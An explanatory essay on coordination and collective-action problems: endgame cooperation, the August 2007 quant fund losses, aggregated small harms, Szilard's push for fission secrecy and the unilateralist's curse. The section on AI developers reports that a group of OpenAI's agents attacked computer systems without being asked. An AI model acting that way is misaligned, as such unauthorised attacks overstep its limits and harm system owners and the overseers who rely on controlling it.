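A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly because it makes successful cooperation worth more while the risk of trying it stays the same. Many researchers had thought that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. If so, people should have cooperated more at the start of the difficult eight-round game than at the start of the easy four-round game. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that players needed the same confidence in the other's cooperation in both games,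 and found no statistically significant difference in first-round cooperation.

With practice, most students settled on cooperating up to a certain round and defecting from then on. In the easy eight-round version, 57 per cent of play fitted this pattern in the first game and 89 per cent in the last. A player who expects her partner to defect from round six does best to defect from round five, so cooperation gradually broke down earlier. Among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the most common breaking point came about one round earlier with every ten games played.

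The experimenters also fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate much longer sessions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent even after long experience, though it was still slowly falling. In the other versions, it soon fell below 10 per cent.

A project with a fixed end should therefore expect trouble near the end, and somewhat earlier if its partners have been through many such endings. It may not need to worry much at the start of a long and valuable relationship. The students played for modest sums and could not carry a reputation from one partner to the next, so people who share acquaintances may cooperate for longer. People probably also pay attention to whether the end is fixed. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players to predict their partners' choices. The predictions were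 generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently when the number of rounds was known.

### Signs that a reaction is aimed at you

A project can look for targeted reactions by comparing what others do after its moves with what they do at other times. Suppose a shopkeeper changes her prices 8 times in 48 weeks. The shop across the road changes its prices in 6 of the 8 weeks that follow her changes, but in only 4 of the other 40. If the two shops' decisions were unrelated, a pattern at least this strong would appear about once in 2,500 times.

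Both shops might still be responding to the same thing, such as a supplier's new price list. The shopkeeper can check whether her rival's branches in towns where she has no shop changed their prices too. She could also toss a coin each week to decide whether to make a small price change, so that the timing doesn't depend on events that affect both shops.

New rules and alliances are usually too rare to count in this way, so she has to look at whom they affect and when they appear. If a market committee limits each trader to one stall a month after she opens her second, and nobody else has two, the rule is probably aimed at her. It is also a warning sign if two competitors who have never worked together agree to share deliveries in the one district she has just entered.

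Even when the timing suggests a reaction, motives can be hard to separate. In 1980 a small newcomer, New York Air, challenged Eastern Air Lines on its profitable shuttle routes from New York to Washington and Boston. Eastern began giving shuttle passengers coupons for half-price cross-country flights. Passengers could use or sell the coupons, so they amounted to a fare cut on the shuttle routes. But Eastern was also trying to enter the cross-country market, where it had many empty seats. Gelman and Salop think the episode could be described as an attempt to drive out New York Air, partly at the expense of United and American, which had decided to accept the coupons.

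A lack of reaction is weaker evidence, since the established firm in the judo example did nothing until the newcomer had taken too many buyers. Contracts can give an earlier clue. Some require a buyer to tell the supplier about any cheaper offer, so the supplier can match it or let the buyer go. A newcomer who finds such clauses should expect the supplier to match her price buyer by buyer, even if her share is tiny. If the supplier has instead promised every customer its lowest price, it can't match her offer to one without cutting its price for all, so it may leave her alone until she is much larger.

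## When many small actors do the same thing

A shopkeeper who watches for rivals that respond to her prices can still miss the problem that arises when people who pay no attention to her make the same decision at the same time and for the same reason.

Suppose forty investment funds each own 0.5 per cent of a company's shares, and the price falls by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent of the shares sold. A fund that sells alone lowers the price by 0.5 per cent, but it loses only about 0.25 per cent on the sale because the price falls gradually as it sells. If all forty funds sell on the same signal, they act as one seller with 20 per cent of the shares. The price falls by 20 per cent, and each fund gets about 10 per cent less than it expected.

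Each fund's own effect is as small as before. If one of the forty kept its shares, the price would still fall by 19.5 per cent. The assumption that a fund's effect is negligible therefore holds for each fund alone but not for all forty together. A manager who sells with the others misjudges her selling price because she estimates it from the size of her own sale rather than from the combined share of everyone who would sell on that signal.

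### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares with computer models suffered losses far larger than any in their records. Most were "market-neutral", meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and sold short (borrowed and sold) an equal value of shares they expected to do badly, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. Some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds had lost between 5 and 30 per cent since the start of the month. Yet the American stock market rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when the heavy losses began.

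Funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo tried to reconstruct the week without seeing them in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). They simulated a simple strategy on thousands of American shares from January 1995 to August 2007. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, so it makes money when those moves reverse.

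Real funds also borrowed to enlarge their positions. At a leverage of 2 to 1, each dollar of a fund's own money supports $1 of purchases and $1 of short sales. At 8 to 1, it supports $4 of each. Khandani and Lo did not know how much leverage the funds used, but they estimated that in 2006 the strategy needed about 8 to 1 to match its 1998 return at 2 to 1.

| August 2007 | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
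|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | 0.50% | 2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | 5.92% | 23.67% |

The strategy's returns in 2006 had typically varied by about half a per cent a day at 2 to 1 leverage. With leverage of 8 to 1, it lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept all its positions until Friday evening would have lost only 2 to 6 per cent that week, depending on how it adjusted them each day. Khandani and Lo think many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the recovery.

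They suggest that one or more large funds first closed out their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. This pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the ones they had sold short. Those funds lost money and reduced their own positions to limit the danger. Each manager's decision was prudent given what she knew, but the reductions caused further losses.

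Funds that follow the same strategy can lose money together even if the strategy isn't a bad one. Khandani and Lo imagine a group of funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one large fund closes its positions in a hurry, all the others lose money, regardless of what the rule would normally earn.

The quick rebound fits this explanation, since bad news about the companies would probably have moved prices for longer. The losses were also worst in companies of intermediate size, where such funds had most reason to trade. But Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and warn that these may be "far off the mark". They had only one simple strategy to work from and no access to the funds' records, so they could not tell whether a lender forced the first sale or several managers had each decided to take less risk.

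Khandani and Lo revised the timing in a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), which used records of individual trades. Their simulations suggest a brief burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. Traders who normally smooth out price movements seem to have withdrawn starting on 8 August. Khandani and Lo also found evidence that funds began closing such positions in July and continued until the end of the year.

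### What a fund could have checked

Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 and 0.13 per cent in 2007. Over the same period, the money in the two most relevant categories of one hedge-fund database grew to more than $160 billion. By 2007 a fund would have needed leverage of about 9 to 1 to match its 1998 return. A manager who was borrowing more each year to earn the same amount could have seen some of this in her own accounts.

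She could also have asked where her ideas came from. Many managers tested their strategies on the same historical data and bought risk software from the same few suppliers, so they were likely to hold similar shares. A supplier might not name its other clients, but it could perhaps say how many it had.

Another sign was how strongly one month's return predicted the next. When assets are easy to trade, people soon exploit such a pattern and remove it, so a persistent one suggests that positions are hard to sell. Khandani and Lo found that this measure had mostly been rising among equity funds since 2000. They also calculated a daily version for a single case chosen after the fact, a natural-gas trade linked to Amaranth, a hedge fund that collapsed in September 2006. The measure had risen above its normal range in April of that year.

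The strategy's history would have been falsely reassuring. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost heavily, but Khandani and Lo found no discernible effect on their simulated strategy. Fewer funds were using such strategies then, and they probably borrowed less, so the results from that period could not show what would happen once many more funds used them.

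None of these checks would have given a date, and returns can also fall because markets are calmer or trading technology has improved. But a manager did not need a date to protect herself. At 2 to 1 leverage, she would have lost about 7 per cent in the three bad days and could probably have waited for Friday. Her returns would have been lower in ordinary years. Khandani and Lo compare the choice of leverage to a prisoner's dilemma, because any manager can gain by borrowing more while the others hold back. She therefore can't count on the others to cut their leverage when she does.

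### Small harms to many people

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a moral version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers once had one victim each, and each turned up the current on his own victim's machine a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

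Each torturer used to cause one victim a harm of size h. He now causes h/1,000 to each of 1,000 people, which still adds up to h, so spreading a harm over more people does not reduce the total.

Milder harms add up in the same way. Suppose 10,000 commuters can take a back road, which always takes 60 minutes, or a motorway, which takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. All of them take the motorway. A driver who switches to the back road still takes an hour, so she gains nothing herself. But she saves each of the other 9,999 drivers about 0.36 seconds, or about an hour in total.

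Adding up small harms is harder to accept when the harm is pain. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, adapts Parfit's case to one victim and a thousand people, each with a switch that slightly increases the electric current through him. If the victim cannot feel the difference between 777 switches and 778, it is hard to see how the extra switch has hurt him, since the current matters only because of how it feels.

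One reply is that the victim feels nothing with no switches on and agony with a thousand, so his experience must change between some pair of neighbouring settings. Kagan holds that all such cases involve thresholds of this kind. Nefsky disputed this in a 2011 reply, arguing that "more painful" may have no sharp boundary, just as no single grain turns a pile of sand into a heap. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's side, arguing that either many of the acts make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

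This dispute matters most for harms that consist entirely of how something feels, because other harms, such as lost minutes or lost fish, add up even if nobody notices each one.

Dividing the blame equally among everyone involved doesn't show how much difference each person made. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If the credit is split equally, each has saved five. The fifth person could then justify joining the group instead of saving someone elsewhere whom only she could reach, even though her joining saves nobody.

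### Harms that start at a threshold

Kagan's main example of a threshold is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but every 25th leads him to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. Her expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. More generally, a 1/n chance of triggering n units of harm is an expected harm of one unit. If the expected harm outweighs the benefit of the meal, she should not buy the chicken.

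Kagan also imagines a light on the counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order and is green most of the rest of the time. A customer who sees green can buy a chicken without causing harm. The 1 in 25 chance therefore applies only to customers who know nothing about where the count stands.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often do have information about how close they are to a threshold. He describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. A buyer who knows Richard's sales can be almost certain that one more shirt won't push them past 18,000.

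The expected effect is the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, times the 5,000 extra shirts that one more sale would then trigger. The table shows this effect for three states of knowledge, using a bell curve for the second and third.

| What the buyer knows about other sales | Chance that his purchase triggers the extra printing | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any number from 15,500 to 20,499 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
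| Average 15,000, standard deviation 500 | About 1 in 80 billion | Almost none |
| Average 18,000, standard deviation 500 | About 1 in 1,250 | 4 |

Budolfson is right that the average effect of many purchases does not by itself give the expected effect of one more. But the third row shows that better information can also raise the estimate. When a group is close to a threshold, one small actor's expected effect can be several times the average.

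Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble the second row, because each stage has some slack. Shops sell unsold meat for dog food, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, even if the price changes slightly. But sales can still affect supply despite slack. Kagan's butcher could start with 30 chickens and order 25 more whenever he has only 5 left. He would always have spares, but every 25th sale would still trigger an order. Finding out which case applies to a particular product would require checking whether small changes in its sales have changed production in the past.

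Some philosophers have suggested ignoring very small chances. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) objected that a very small chance can still matter if it affects enough people. He used an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote is then worth $300 to the country on average, but only a ten-thousandth of a cent to the voter. If one candidate has a safe lead, the chance is much smaller and the argument may fail. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky uses Budolfson's point about slack to question appeals to tiny chances in general.

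The voter's and the commuter's choices barely affect their own lives, but may still do other people significant good or harm. A small project run only for its own results can ignore its effects on others, but one with a public purpose cannot, since most of its effect falls on people outside it.

### From mean fields to Kant

One commenter on Constantin's essay, who had come across mean field theory in physics, said that it assumes everyone behaves like you, which is not quite the same as assuming that you have no effect. On that assumption, if you follow a principle, everyone else does too. The commenter thought this led naturally to Kant's rule that you should act only on principles that you could will to be universal laws. This argument combines three different claims.

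A driver who sees why the motorway appeals to her can infer that it appeals to other people. In a mean-field game, she uses this inference only to predict the traffic. In the example above, this reasoning puts every driver on the motorway, and the trip takes an hour. Someone choosing for all 10,000 drivers would send half of them each way, so the motorway would take 30 minutes and the back road 60, for an average of 45. Both calculations assume that drivers are alike, so that assumption alone does not lead to Kantian reasoning.

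A stronger claim is that one actor's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. If forty funds run the same software and one manager's program recommends selling, the other 39 managers probably have the same recommendation, so she should expect a lower price. It does not follow that the others would keep their shares if she kept hers. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should consider what her choice would indicate about the others, or only what it would cause.

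Kagan sets aside the moral claim "I should choose as if for all" because it can condemn an act that has no bad results. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) adds that there is no point in acting as though others would cooperate if they are certain to cause the harm whatever you do. For example, if the other crews on a lake are going to wipe out the fish this season regardless, one crew staying ashore won't save any fish.

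The fund manager needs only the first claim, although the second helps her judge when the others will sell. The moral argument about spread-out harms doesn't depend on any of the three, because the driver who takes the back road saves other people an hour whatever they are like. If a harm has a threshold, she also has to forecast what others will do to know how close the threshold is.

The Kantian claim matters to someone who thinks it wrong to join in even when her act has no expected effect. One alternative is Nefsky's argument that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to it. *What Is the Point of Helping?* notes that others accept that these are unfortunate situations in which no individual does wrong.

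### Measuring the group

A project can test for this problem by listing what leads it to act, such as a data feed, a consultant's advice or a common rule of thumb, and asking who else relies on the same sources. It should then add up everyone's shares and use the total to forecast prices, crowding or remaining room.

Suppose a donor plans to give $50,000 to a health programme that a well-known charity guide recommends. The programme can use another $4 million this year, so her gift would be 1.25 per cent of that. If 200 donors each follow the guide and offer the same amount, they will offer $10 million in total, two and a half times what the programme can use. She can check whether this is happening by asking the programme how much others have already pledged.

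The members of the group do not have to act in perfect unison. Among the 10,000 drivers who chose a road at random in the earlier example, chance typically moved the split by only half a percentage point. If any two drivers' choices instead have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because a few of them listen to the same traffic report, the typical difference is about

½ × √(1/10,000 + 0.01),

or 5 percentage points. That is as much as with 100 independent drivers. Adding more drivers barely helps, because the 0.01 stays the same however large the crowd becomes.

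A project can estimate the correlation from past decisions, but the estimate may be too low if the group hasn't yet been through a crisis. Funds that trade differently in a calm month may all have to sell when a shared lender asks for its money back. So the list should also include lenders, landlords and insurers who could force many of their customers to act in the same week.

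## When success itself could do harm

A fund or a driver does harm when many others act the same way, but a research team can do harm on its own by solving a problem that would have been better left unsolved.

Constantin's sixth case was the researcher who is far from solving a technical problem and can therefore, she thinks, share results freely without worrying about success. The argument has four premises:

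- Success is distant, so one more result brings it only slightly closer.
- General rules such as "do good work" and "share what you learn" have a good record.
- Arguments that this particular discovery will do harm depend on many separate claims, and at least one of them is usually wrong.
- If success comes closer, there will be time to reconsider.

Constantin assumes, without saying so, that a researcher can change course later. Otherwise, the researcher would have to think about success from the start.

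### Long arguments and long records

Suppose a biologist worries that publishing a method for making a toxin will lead to an attack. Five things would have to be true: the method works outside her laboratory, someone who wants to hurt people reads about it, he has the skill to use it, nobody stops him, and he has no other way of doing the same damage. If each has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is 1 in 32. A vivid story with five steps can easily feel much more likely than that, so Constantin has good reason to distrust such arguments.

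However, a small chance of harm can still matter if enough people are affected, just as the small chance that a single vote decides an election can matter. The method may also be able to do harm in several ways. If there are ten independent ways, each with a 1 in 32 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is more than a quarter.

The essay also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site, where a commenter asked why general rules deserve more trust than arguments about a particular case. Constantin replied that several centuries of experience support the rules. She is highly confident that "the Baconian project has been working". That project, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, is the effort to improve human life through shared knowledge. Ordinary experience also suggests that people who solve other people's problems usually do good.

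The commenter answered that this record covers familiar settings and fairly modest goals, so it is weak evidence for someone who cares about everyone's long-term future and faces something unprecedented, such as the arrival of machines far more capable than people. Open science also helped to bring about the industrial revolution, and with it factory farming and technologies that could threaten human survival. Anyone who expects the past benefits to continue has to assume that whatever produced them will still operate in the new setting. The commenter argued that this assumption is also a long chain of claims, and looks simpler only because nobody has spelled them out.

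Arithmetic supports part of this objection. If each discovery of some kind had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, 300 in a row would all be harmless about 5 per cent of the time. A record of 300 harmless discoveries is therefore fairly good evidence that the chance is below 1 per cent, but not that it is below 0.1 per cent. If the disaster would be a thousand times as bad as the usual benefit is good, the researcher needs to know whether the chance is below 0.1 per cent.

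Other commenters raised problems that don't depend on the size of the harm. One pointed out that in a very big world, a researcher can discover dangerous information by accident, and suggested telling a few suitable institutions before the public. A team may be decades from an HIV vaccine and still create a more infectious virus next week, so its distance from its goal is a poor guide to how close it is to a harmful by-product.

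Another commenter argued that the people who maintain a rule often write the record of how it has worked, while the harm falls on others. The commenter's example was General Electric's practice of ranking employees against each other. Managers could point to decades of use as proof that it worked, but the commenter thought it punished cooperation. A researcher who relies on the record of open publication should likewise ask whether it includes the people whom published discoveries have harmed.

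Believing there will be time to reconsider can also discourage people from preparing. A reader of the essay recalled warning friends in a political movement about 15 years earlier that some of its habits would be harmful if it ever became powerful. They answered that the movement would always be tiny. It did gain power, and the reader thought it suffered from not having dealt with those habits.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

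The physicist Leo Szilard spent years trying to get his colleagues to prepare for a discovery that most of them thought unlikely. In 1933, as a refugee in England, he realised that if an atomic nucleus gave off two particles when struck by one, each could strike another nucleus and start a chain reaction that might release enormous energy. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes a letter in which Szilard predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

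In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

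On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative first letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. Szilard warned of extremely dangerous bombs, but he described the letter as a precaution and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the Paris team published its finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

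The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Fermi reluctantly accepted a majority decision to delay printing. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clearly safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington that was also studying uranium supported the plan.

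In early April the French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. This was partly a misunderstanding, since that group had seen only the few neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this and asked again, but Joliot cabled that he thought they should publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons.

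Joliot gave two reasons for refusing in his letter of 19 April. He supported the idea of an agreement, but thought it would have to include every laboratory likely to study the question. He added that newspapers and journals had already explained how much energy fission could release. He wrote that these were his only reasons, but Weart lists others that the team recalled later. Joliot believed in open science, and the team feared that others would publish first and needed money for research on nuclear power. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only known backers were two refugees. Joliot may have left some reasons out of a polite refusal, and his colleagues may have added some in hindsight.

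The number in the April paper mattered because a chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one other. If a fission releases n neutrons, and a fraction f of them go on to split another nucleus, the reaction grows when

n·f > 1.

The Columbia group had estimated n, the number of neutrons released per fission, at about 2. A chain reaction would then need more than half of the neutrons to split another nucleus, which looked barely possible. The French estimate lowered the requirement to between a quarter and a third. (The true value of n is about 2.5, which makes the requirement 40 per cent.) The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

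Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939. In America, which was still neutral, Szilard first withheld his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February 1940 to hold back his paper on how a reactor might work. That spring, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it was suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret too, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague made the same request.

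In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also split. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process and had also missed its importance. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Within a few weeks Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones, but Breit had told the editors he expected these to be published eventually with their original dates.

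Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon themselves later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. If Fermi had published, they could have compared his figure with theirs and perhaps found the mistake. The secrecy also hurt Fermi's future allies, because the British, too, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

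### What showed that success was close

Until 1939, a sceptic could say that nobody knew of a nucleus that would sustain a chain reaction. By March of that year, the main uncertainty was a number that at least two laboratories were already trying to measure. A project is probably much closer to being able to do harm when the question changes from whether any method could work to whether a particular quantity is large enough.

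Even then, Fermi, Niels Bohr and the Paris team believed that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. But by the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain had worked out that physicists could separate enough of uranium's rare, easily split form to make a bomb, and Turner had found the route through plutonium. People who estimate how long something will take from the only method they know will tend to overestimate, because somebody may find a faster one.

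The case is also evidence against assuming there will be time to reconsider. Szilard had the outline of a plan in 1935, but after the news of fission he and his colleagues took about 17 months to get American physicists to follow something like it, and some agreed only because of the world war. By then the neutron count had been in print for more than a year.

We can't tell from one famous case how often such fears are justified, because scientists have worried about many discoveries that turned out to be harmless. Szilard himself wrote to Joliot in July 1939 that, as far as he could see, the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. He hoped physicists could still set up a "second line of defense" later if they needed one.

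### The unilateralist's curse

The plan of March 1939 needed every capable team to agree, and it failed when one refused. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general version of this problem. Several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each takes it if she judges that it would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, one agent who misjudges it is enough to cause the harm.

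Suppose ten groups can each release something harmful, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all ten hold it back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the chance of a release is 65 per cent. In general, with N groups and a chance p of error, it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Groups able to release it | Chance of release if each has a 10% chance of error | Chance of error that would keep the total at 10% |
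|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.5% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards release. The Paris team fits the example only partly, because it also had competitors to beat and thought the secret was already out.

The result depends heavily on the groups' errors being independent. If all ten groups used the same evidence and always reached the same judgement, the chance of release would be only 10 per cent. The danger here comes from disagreement, unlike in August 2007, when the funds were in danger because they acted alike.

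Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each agent should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The agents can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but it can be slow, and it may be unsafe when the dangerous act is itself sharing information.

An agent can also correct her own estimate by asking what it would mean if she were the only one in favour. Sensible auction bidders similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is often the person who overestimated it most. In one of the paper's examples, initiatives are equally likely to be good or bad, with a typical value one unit away from zero, and each agent's estimate is typically off by one unit. A single agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if her estimate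 is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* objects to informal discussions that treat the curse as affecting every kind of agent.

Alternatively, the agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. If the ten groups acted only when at least six judged release to be safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65 per cent to about 1 in 7,000. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for continuing.

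It is unclear who should vote. A vote among those who can take the step may lean towards going ahead, because some people who thought it harmful may, for that reason, never have developed the means to take it. Such a vote also leaves out everyone else the step would affect.

### The cost of too much caution

A rule that stops a lone group from acting when it is mistaken also stops a lone group that is right when the others are wrong. Suppose a new idea is good, but each of ten researchers has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising this. If any of them can try it alone, the chance that somebody does is 97 per cent. If at least six must agree, the chance that it is tried falls to about 5 per cent. The curse can also work in reverse. If ten countries must all sign a good treaty and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as bad, the chance that at least one will refuse is 65 per cent.

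Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity may not have done more good than harm in the past. Much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. They add that scholars were once too deferential for other reasons, which the curse may have partly corrected. Modern science, they say, rewards people for being first and may need the opposite correction.

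*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) suggests that the curse matters most where no later check will catch a mistake, which is more likely with new technologies, weak regulation or very rare disasters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch the problem. Similarly, a market economy benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless.

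People also have little data on rare disasters, so their estimates may differ widely. If an initiative is three units worse than doing nothing and estimates are typically off by one unit, each agent has about a 1 in 740 chance of thinking it good, and the chance that at least one of ten agents does is about 1.3 per cent. If estimates are typically off by three units, the chance that at least one of the ten thinks it good rises to 82 per cent.

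### AI developers and the pace of research

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter applied these questions to AI, asking whether society is enough larger than a language model to absorb its errors. Another worried more about readers who would use such arguments to abandon ordinary morality. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally agreements with authoritarian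 governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that evaluators without government force behind them will end up serving the companies they inspect. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, other critics range from those who call the essay marketing before a share sale to those who say only a complete stop would be enough. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and Chinese officials were hostile, so the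 proposal faces Joliot's difficulty that an agreement has to include everyone able to do the work.

### Signs that distance has gone

One sign is that the next step can't be undone. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Publication is similar, because nobody can make readers forget what they have learned. Suppose a result has a 95 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Publishing now gives 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 units of good on average. If the team could find out for certain whether the result is harmful by waiting a year, and would lose 1 unit of good by doing so, then waiting and publishing only if it is harmless gives 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5. The team should therefore wait, even though publishing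 now would do good on average.

A project is also no longer at a safe distance from harm if others could finish the work from what is already in print. The team may judge this poorly, since neither Turner nor the Berkeley physicists saw what their papers meant for building a bomb. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works, which was then a closely guarded secret. A team can test its own work by giving its published papers to a trusted colleague from a neighbouring field and asking her to see how far she can get in a month.

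The last comparison is between the time left before success and the time needed to prepare for it. A team that waits until the two are equal has probably waited too long, because its estimate of the time left could be badly wrong. Suppose it estimates a 50 per cent chance of success within ten years, with the same risk in every year. If preparations take three years, there is a 19 per cent chance that success will come first. Work can continue during the preparations. Under the plan that Weisskopf cabled to Paris, physicists would have kept experimenting and submitting papers, and only the printing would have been delayed.

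## When the decision model leaves out something that matters

A decision calculation can be correct at every step and still give bad advice if the list of possibilities it starts with omits something important. A team deciding whether to publish now or wait a year needs to list only two possibilities, that its result is harmless and that it is harmful. A physicist studying uranium in 1937 could not have made even that short list, because hardly anyone suspected that the nucleus could split. Leonard Savage, whose theory underlies most such calculations, took this problem seriously and did not claim to have solved it.

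### Savage's omelette

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, explains his terms with the example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten. The cook can choose among three acts, the egg can be in one of two states, and each combination of act and state has a consequence.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
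| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage sets out seven postulates for consistent preferences. One requires that a person who prefers a first act to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven chooses as if she had given each state a probability and each consequence a number for how much she values it (its utility), and then picked the act with the highest average, or expected, utility. The probabilities are her own, so another person may have different ones.

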